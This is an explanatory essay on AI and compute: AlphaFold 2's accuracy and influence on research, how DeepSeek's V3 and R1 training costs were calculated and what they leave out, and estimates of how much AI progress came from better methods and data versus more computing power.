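The contest covered only 87 protein domains, the parts of a protein that fold more or less independently, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in the training data. The median backbone error on these chains was 1.46 Å, so the network's accuracy was not limited to the contest proteins.

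They also removed or replaced parts of the network and found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. A test with the sequence databases shows why it's hard to measure how much each part contributed. Removing one database lowered the average GDT by 0.4 points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1, because either one could largely replace the other. Parts of a network can overlap in the same way, so removing them one at a time may understate how much they matter.

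### What remains hard

AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, but many proteins change shape as they work. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that for T1027, a contest protein that seemed to move a great deal, the prediction fitted the laboratory data less well than the experimenters' own model. Accuracy also falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Newer systems still have trouble predicting the effects of one or a few mutations, according to *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*.

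AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) calls it a modest improvement over AlphaFold 2 in the 2024 contest, CASP16. Scores for single proteins have barely risen since 2020, mainly because most predictions already agree with experiments about as well as experimental error allows. On proteins with no known relatives, AlphaFold 2 did better than AlphaFold 3, according to the review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*.

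Predictions for groups of proteins have more room for improvement, especially for antibodies bound to their targets, where evolution provides little evidence about which positions touch. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that a Chinese team came first in several categories at CASP17 in 2026, including single proteins and immune complexes, with a system that runs several prediction engines and selects among their results.

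### Effects on research and drug discovery

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute offer more than 260 million predictions in the free *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. In 2024 John Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026) that DeepMind has since dissolved the team. The database remains available.

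Hill and Stein measured the predictions' effect on research by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure, and so gained little, with proteins that now had a usable structure for the first time. After 2021, basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others. The number of new experimental structures hardly changed, because experimenters used the predictions to help interpret their data rather than to replace experiments. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) likewise reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release.

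Effects on medicine are harder to find. Hill and Stein saw no shift in early drug research towards the newly predicted proteins within three years, but their estimate is noisy, and drug companies don't publish all of their tests. Google DeepMind (2025) gives a more favorable picture. It cites an Innovation Growth Lab study in which AlphaFold 2 users submitted over 40 percent more novel experimental structures, and research linked to AlphaFold 2 was twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles as typical work in structural biology. But the Innovation Growth Lab describes the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as moderate and mixed in *AI and science are colliding*. The 40 percent difference may also partly reflect who uses the tool, since Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it.

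### Design, scale and data

AlphaFold 2 may show that good design can produce a large advance with modest compute. The attention mechanism and the protein archives were already available to everyone. DeepMind mostly added ways to build knowledge about evolution and geometry into the network, which let it learn more from limited data. Such progress would be hard to predict from trends in computing power.

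The other reading is that specialized design is a shortcut that matters less as models grow. Biohub, a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, trained a language model called ESMC to fill in hidden amino acids in about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Training took 2.37 × 10²³ operations, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, or more than 20 times as many as for one AlphaFold 2 network. Biohub's structure predictor, ESMFold2, builds on this model and can work without an alignment. On antibodies bound to their targets, it passed 50 percent of tests from a single sequence, compared with 47 percent for AlphaFold 3 with alignments, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. *SimpleFold* (2025) replaces the pair table and the triangle updates with general-purpose transformer blocks, and reports that its results improve with scale.

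The scaled-up approach still relies partly on AlphaFold 2's design. ESMC's training data include AlphaFold 2 predictions, as Latent Space's *ESM* points out, so the newer model benefits indirectly from alignments even though it doesn't require them. ESMFold2 also has a specialized structure module, and Biohub recommends adding alignments for difficult proteins. A lead of three points is small. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, quote outside scientists who want to know how the model handles unusual proteins and note that Biohub didn't compare it directly with some strong open models. General-purpose AI systems are further behind. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can search protein databases, but much less accurately when they can't.

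The evidence fits a mix of the two readings, in which design made the advance possible in 2020 and scale later replaced some of that design. Both approaches depended on data that took decades to collect. At $100,000 per structure, repeating the experiments for 100,000 proteins would cost about $10 billion, far more than AlphaFold 2's computing cost.

Similar methods have done less well where such data are scarce. At CASP16, deep learning was no better than traditional methods at predicting RNA structures, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training. The evidence from drug binding is more direct. Five drug companies helped train OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 of their private structures, and the share of highly accurate predictions on 1,056 test cases rose from about a third to more than half.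 Inc. Russia reported the result, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

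## How cheap was DeepSeek's training?

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training V3, its general-purpose language model, had cost $5.6 million. The figure is credible for what it covers, but it leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent.

### From V2 to R1

According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer bought 10,000 GPUs in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. DeepSeek's V2 model of May 2024 had 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and introduced a form of attention that needs much less memory. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, on January 20, 2025 (DeepSeek's list of releases, 2026). These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

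The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares V3 with two leading American models. DeepSeek ran the tests itself.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

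DeepSeek drew wider attention only with R1. Investors sold technology shares because they feared cheap models would threaten companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the fall baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought V3 was the real innovation and that people should have noticed it a month earlier.

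### Checking the $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The 6ND rule offers a check on the hours. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took

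6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about ten times as many as GPT-3. Spread over 2.664 million hours, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per GPU per second. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the H800's peak speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the GPUs ran at about 23 percent of their peak. That is an unremarkable rate, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. If anything, it thought the run looked expensive for a model of this design.

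The estimate still relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters of the published model, but as Amodei points out, outsiders can't verify that figure.

### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying and running DeepSeek's own servers. Patel and colleagues estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them costs another $944 million. Those servers also handle users' requests and High-Flyer's trading, so only part of that cost should be counted toward V3.

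Other developers also spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with roughly 10 percent going to the final runs of released models. At that ratio, a $5.6 million run would imply about $56 million of research computing. DeepSeek's ratio is unknown, but Epoch AI found that final runs also made up a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

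In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. The news site heise reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that the company used 512 H800 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 GPU-hours. V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, but it relied on reasoning examples written by an internal version of R1, and the 5,000 hours appear not to include training that version.

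Epoch AI had earlier estimated R1's cost at around $1 million. It assumed 65,536 responses per training step, whereas DeepSeek used 512 for R1-Zero. That assumption was 128 times too high, but the cost estimate was only about three times too high. Longer responses may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning probably also used the GPUs less efficiently than pretraining did.

### Storing less about earlier text

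V3's mixture-of-experts design saves a great deal of computation because each token uses less than 6 percent of the parameters. DeepSeek also used four other techniques to save resources. Latent attention mainly makes the model cheaper to run, 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping communication with computation mainly make it cheaper to train, and multi-token prediction helps with both.

As a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache for reuse. Each of V3's 61 layers has 128 attention heads, and each head uses 128 numbers per key and 128 per value. Ordinary attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

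Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, stores a compressed version:

1. A learned matrix shrinks the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 512.
2. The program stores these 512 numbers, plus a 64-number key that records the token's position and serves all the heads.
3. When the model writes a later token, two other learned matrices can expand the 512 numbers back into keys and values for all 128 heads.

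At 2 bytes per number, the cache sizes compare as follows:

| | Numbers per token and layer | Memory per token | Memory for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 0.07 MB | 9 GB |

This is a 98 percent reduction. Patel and colleagues give 93.3 percent, probably because their baseline is a model whose heads already shared some keys and values. A smaller cache lets the same GPUs serve more users at once.

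But the method needs extra arithmetic to work with the compressed numbers. Epoch AI estimates that in V3, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The method does little to help training directly, because training doesn't need this kind of cache.

### Arithmetic in 8 bits

Nvidia's GPUs can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. In the format DeepSeek used, the largest is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. If one number in a large matrix is 4,480, the program has to divide the whole matrix by 10 to make it fit, and an entry of 0.005 then becomes 0.0005 and rounds to zero.

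DeepSeek limited the effect of extreme values by scaling small groups of numbers separately, as QLoRA does. It scaled the numbers that pass between layers in groups of 128, so an extreme value affected only the other 127 in its group. It scaled the weights in blocks of 128 by 128.

Errors can also build up when the GPU adds the products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the H800's limited precision caused errors of nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the master copy of the weights and sensitive parts of the network, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

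DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues write that leading American developers had already trained with 8 bits for some time. But DeepSeek published the details, and in its report it describes V3 as the first demonstration of the method on an extremely large model.

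### Predicting two tokens

During training, V3 predicts the next token and also the one after it. A small extra module makes the second prediction, and its errors count towards the loss at a reduced weight. The second prediction adds some computation per token, so it saves money only if the model learns more from the same text.

DeepSeek tested this by training a 229-billion-parameter model on 540 billion tokens with and without the module. With it, scores rose from 44.5 to 53.7 percent on HumanEval's programming problems and from 72.3 to 74.0 percent on GSM8K. The MMLU score fell slightly, from 67.5 to 66.6 percent, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. The results suggest a modest overall benefit, with the largest gain in programming.

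The module's benefit is easier to measure when the model is in use. The module can predict the second token, and the main model checks that prediction during its next pass. If the prediction matches the main model's own output, the pass yields two tokens instead of one. V3 accepts 85 to 90 percent of these predictions, so it produces almost 1.9 tokens per pass, and DeepSeek measured a 1.8-fold increase in speed.

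### Computing while data travel

V3 spreads the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the GPUs have to exchange a lot of data. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export rules, computes as fast as the H100 but has slower connections. DeepSeek found that moving the data took about as long as the computation. If the GPUs had done the two in turn, they would have been idle about half the time.

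DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, divides the work into chunks so that the GPUs can compute one chunk while sending and receiving the data for another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. However, 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU had to handle communication instead of computation.

Epoch AI calculated that just sending the tokens to their experts once in every layer could otherwise have taken 11 days over the slower connections, assuming 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek sent them in 8 bits, which halves that time, but the results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass needs its own transfers. Without these measures, communication could easily have taken longer than the entire 55-day pretraining run.

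### Did the cost break the trend?

V3 looked very cheap to train compared with other open-weight models. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes people's alarm at figures that made Meta look wasteful with its GPUs. The comparison had some basis, since Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 70B used about twice as much training compute as V3 and performed significantly worse.

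Amodei argued that V3's training cost was nevertheless in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold per year, so a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time of V3. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, which he thought accounted for about another factor of two. By these estimates, ordinary progress and V3's lower quality would together make it about eight times cheaper to train than those models.

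V3's $5.6 million cost was ahead of the eightfold trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. Amodei disclosed only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so readers can't closely check his conclusion that DeepSeek was on trend at best. He also ran a competing company and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

But independent analysts reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI attributed V3's advantage over Llama to ordinary progress in methods and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American developers in efficiency. Patel and colleagues noted that GPT-4o was more than half a year old when V3 matched it, though they credited DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and capability first.

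R1's price made it look like more of a breakthrough than it was. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thinks the gap came mostly from OpenAI's large profit margin. According to Patel and colleagues, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1.

The evidence favors Amodei's reading over the view that V3 broke with the trend. V3's cost is also a poor guide to the cost of reaching a level of ability first. A company that follows can avoid some of the leaders' failed experiments, and V3's training text included answers written by OpenAI's models.

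### DeepSeek in 2026

Amodei expected developers to spend any savings on better models rather than on fewer chips. DeepSeek's own history fits this. It raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, its first outside funding, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), and it has been expanding its staff and computing capacity. Its largest model has also grown:

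| Model | First release | Stored parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 billion | 49 billion |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing |

V4.1-Flash continues the effort to make models cheap to use. It activates half as many parameters when processing input as when generating output, and DeepSeek (2026) says its cache needs a quarter of the GPU memory of the previous generation's. This matters for agents, programs that reread the same material many times during long tasks. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours, just over a quarter of R1's original price. The company considers V4.1-Flash better than the much larger V4-Pro, which it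 is phasing out. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that early outside tests support the claim of good value but don't show a clear lead in ability.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with an earlier estimate of three months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

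Open developers have stayed this close with much less computing power. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 in December 2025, four months after GPT-5 scored 150, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It relies on private tests and acknowledges that the services used to run open models may make them perform worse. DeepSeek said in April that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to The Indian Express's *DeepSeek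 unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*.

Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to practical use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. It says two newer open models from DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

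## How much progress came from methods and how much from computing power?

Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was on trend depended on a guess that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports that published estimates of how fast better methods and data reduce the compute needed vary from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The data are limited, and the studies measure different things. The most important methods also save more compute when a developer has more of it, so it is hard to separate the contribution of methods from that of computing power.

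### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss of 2.5 and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4. A developer can use the new method to reach the same performance with a quarter of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would have needed four times as much under the old method.

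*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the best image classifier of 2012 took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

Researchers usually assume that gains multiply, so they compare them on a logarithmic scale. If one method gives a 10-fold gain and another a 100-fold gain, the total gain is 1,000-fold, or three factors of ten, and the first method accounts for one of the three.

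### Estimates from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula for the loss, dropped the constant floor, and let parameters and training tokens become more effective every year:

L = A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

Here t is the time in years, and a and b are the rates of improvement. If a = 0.3, for example, a model with a billion parameters performs as well as one with 1.35 billion did a year earlier.

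By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The trend implies that it fell about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in compute used accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth.

Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor improved the models' predictions, averaging over every possible order of adding the factors. By this method, larger models and datasets account for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. They account for 87 percent of the improvement between a transformer from 2018 and Gopher in 2021.

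The estimated 22,000-fold gain is open to doubt because no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Better methods and larger computing budgets also arrived together, so their effects can easily be confused in a statistical fit.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If the developers with the best methods feel less need for huge datasets, models trained on less text will do surprisingly well. Extra data will then look less useful than it is, and the formula will overestimate how much of the improvement over time came from methods. If the best developers also use the most data, it will underestimate that share. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year could look like 93 percent in the first case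 or 16.5 percent in the second.

Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Whitfill's first rough conclusion is that the rate of progress could be overstated ninefold, and correcting for this would lower the estimate from 2.7-fold a year to about 12 percent a year. He stresses that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. But Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch AI article, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

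### Testing one component at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Newer version | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, applied to each unit's output | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
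| Position encoding | Rotary | Sine and cosine pattern | 1.44 |
| Normalization, which keeps numbers in a stable range | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Two older schedules | under 1.05 |

The changes produce a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them at once to recreate an early transformer, leaving the optimizer unchanged. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 3.55, but they measured only 1.33. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, they predicted 21.7 and measured 7.9. They suggest that the parts of a network are adapted to one another, so an old component does worse in a new design than in its original one.

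Narang and colleagues at Google found in 2021 that many improvements to the transformer don't carry over to new settings. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, they tested a large number of published changes in a single codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and most of those that did help were minor or had been developed in the same codebase.

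A third group, including Josephson and Sanderson, got a slightly larger total in tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention, had a combined gain of about 3.5. This isn't strictly comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' figures, because FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations.

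None of these results comes close to 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better tokenizers, the total for small models is below 100.

### Why the transformer's gain grows

The missing progress could come from scale-dependent advances, whose gain grows with the compute used. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. They fitted a power law to each family:

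L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss for any model. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for early transformers and 0.093 for modern ones, so a transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows.

To match the loss of a modern transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own at equal loss. When the transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must increase about 24-fold, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the scaling trends to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77.

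Early and modern transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent, which suggests that the refinements made after 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Using published models, Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only a factor of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 46. But they assumed that the transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every scale, so their formula can't capture a difference in scaling exponents.

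### Two advances, 88 percent

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the compute budget for 2023 based on the average trend among notable models. The largest budgets were much higher.

| Advance | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan and colleagues' law | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
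| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,400 | 100% |

The first two rows together make up 88 percent. The "everything else" row appears to be the measured 1.33 for newer transformer components times 2 for mixture-of-experts layers. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the difference.

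The size of the total is very uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the total is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the tests used texts of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer ones.

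The estimated twofold gain from mixture-of-experts comes from other researchers' papers, whose estimates of its size differ. For example, the Switch Transformer matched its dense counterpart in a seventh of the training time. If the gain were sevenfold, the top two advances would still account for 76 percent of the logarithm of the total gain.

Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3.7 for Chinchilla assumes that developers actually followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice before 2022. It is also calculated from the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be faulty. The corrected constants give about 2.4. This would give the transformer more of the credit without changing the total, because the transformer's figure of 352 comes from dividing a larger gain by the Chinchilla figure.

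The finding that a few advances dominate is therefore more reliable than the estimates for each advance. It covers only the methods that Gundlach and colleagues counted, and they did not count data.

### Better training text

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers now choose and process their training text much more carefully, to suit the tasks they care about. He thinks the older Llama 2 probably knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that knowledge. On this view, part of the measured progress comes from training models for the tasks that people test.

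In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text raised scores by 12.0, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design raised them by 3.7.

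Again, the gains don't fully multiply. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but changing both together produced a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste. They also think a low gain understates the value of newer designs, because many design changes were made to keep very large training runs from failing, and a run with 10¹⁹ operations doesn't need that protection. Their results show that data can matter more than design at small scale, but they can't rule out that design matters more for frontier models.

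If Gundlach and colleagues' table should also include a twelvefold gain from data, the share credited to the transformer and Chinchilla falls from 88 to about 68 percent.

### Why the yearly rates differ

Two further estimates use benchmark scores of complete models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume

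capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k = 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which comes in several sizes trained in the same way. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute every year. The estimate depends heavily on k, and the three Llama generations give results from 4-fold to 20-fold, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50. It also assumes that progress is the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict.

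MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each capability level, it fits a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute required. The median decline across these lines is 16-fold a year, and an average with weights chosen by judgment is 60-fold.

| Source | Yearly gain | What it measures |
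|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Benchmark scores of small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Pretraining loss, extrapolated to larger budgets, without data |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | Pretraining loss of published models, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Benchmark scores of frontier models |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Cheapest way to match an existing level, 2023–2025 |

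Much of the spread is easy to explain. The lower three rates mostly leave out post-training, while the upper two partly include it. Small experiments also miss gains that appear only at scale.

Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, and the compute spent on the stronger model usually isn't counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. Training on a stronger model's answers saves the follower compute, but it doesn't make the stronger model easier to build. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models trained this way from its estimate.

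*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three figures that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one tracks pretraining loss, another is Amodei's guess, and the third comes from the prices of open models.

Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. He adds that this estimate might change from day to day.

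### What pretraining measures leave out

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, yet it improved PaLM's results on school mathematics problems more than an eightfold increase in size did. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). According to Epoch AI's summary of their result, an individual method usually improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models' gain on difficult science and mathematics questions was equivalent to about 10 times more training compute.

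Measured gains from post-training depend even more on the test than gains from pretraining do. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times as large, so by their judgment human feedback helped more than a 100-fold increase in model size. But human feedback barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. Many post-training methods also move part of the cost from training to use, since a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering is more expensive to run.

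Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out savings that don't reduce the number of operations, such as DeepSeek's overlap of communication and computation. It can't be calculated for a task that the older method couldn't have solved with any amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown thought such new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than efficiency.

### Dividing the credit

For pretraining up to 2023, computing power contributed more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale under all of these estimates. Its share is 58 percent if methods gave a 22,000-fold gain, as Ho and colleagues estimate, about 63 percent with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3,360-fold, and about 93 percent if Whitfill's ninefold correction is right.

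The balance may have shifted since then. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If methods and data improve sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests, they contribute about 56 percent of progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. It attributes this improvement more to better data than to scale-dependent methods.

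Any division of progress between methods and computing power is partly arbitrary, because the two reinforce each other. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the methods in their study together produce only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360-fold at their 2023 compute budget. On a logarithmic scale, nearly two thirds of the larger gain appears only if a developer has both the newer methods and the larger budget.

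The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. If developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer on ever larger budgets, their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense transformers. A study that uses LSTMs as its baseline could therefore report rapid progress in methods during years when nobody invented a new method.

### The bitter lesson

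In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power win in the long run. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built human knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while. Systems that used search and learning with much more computation then overtook them.

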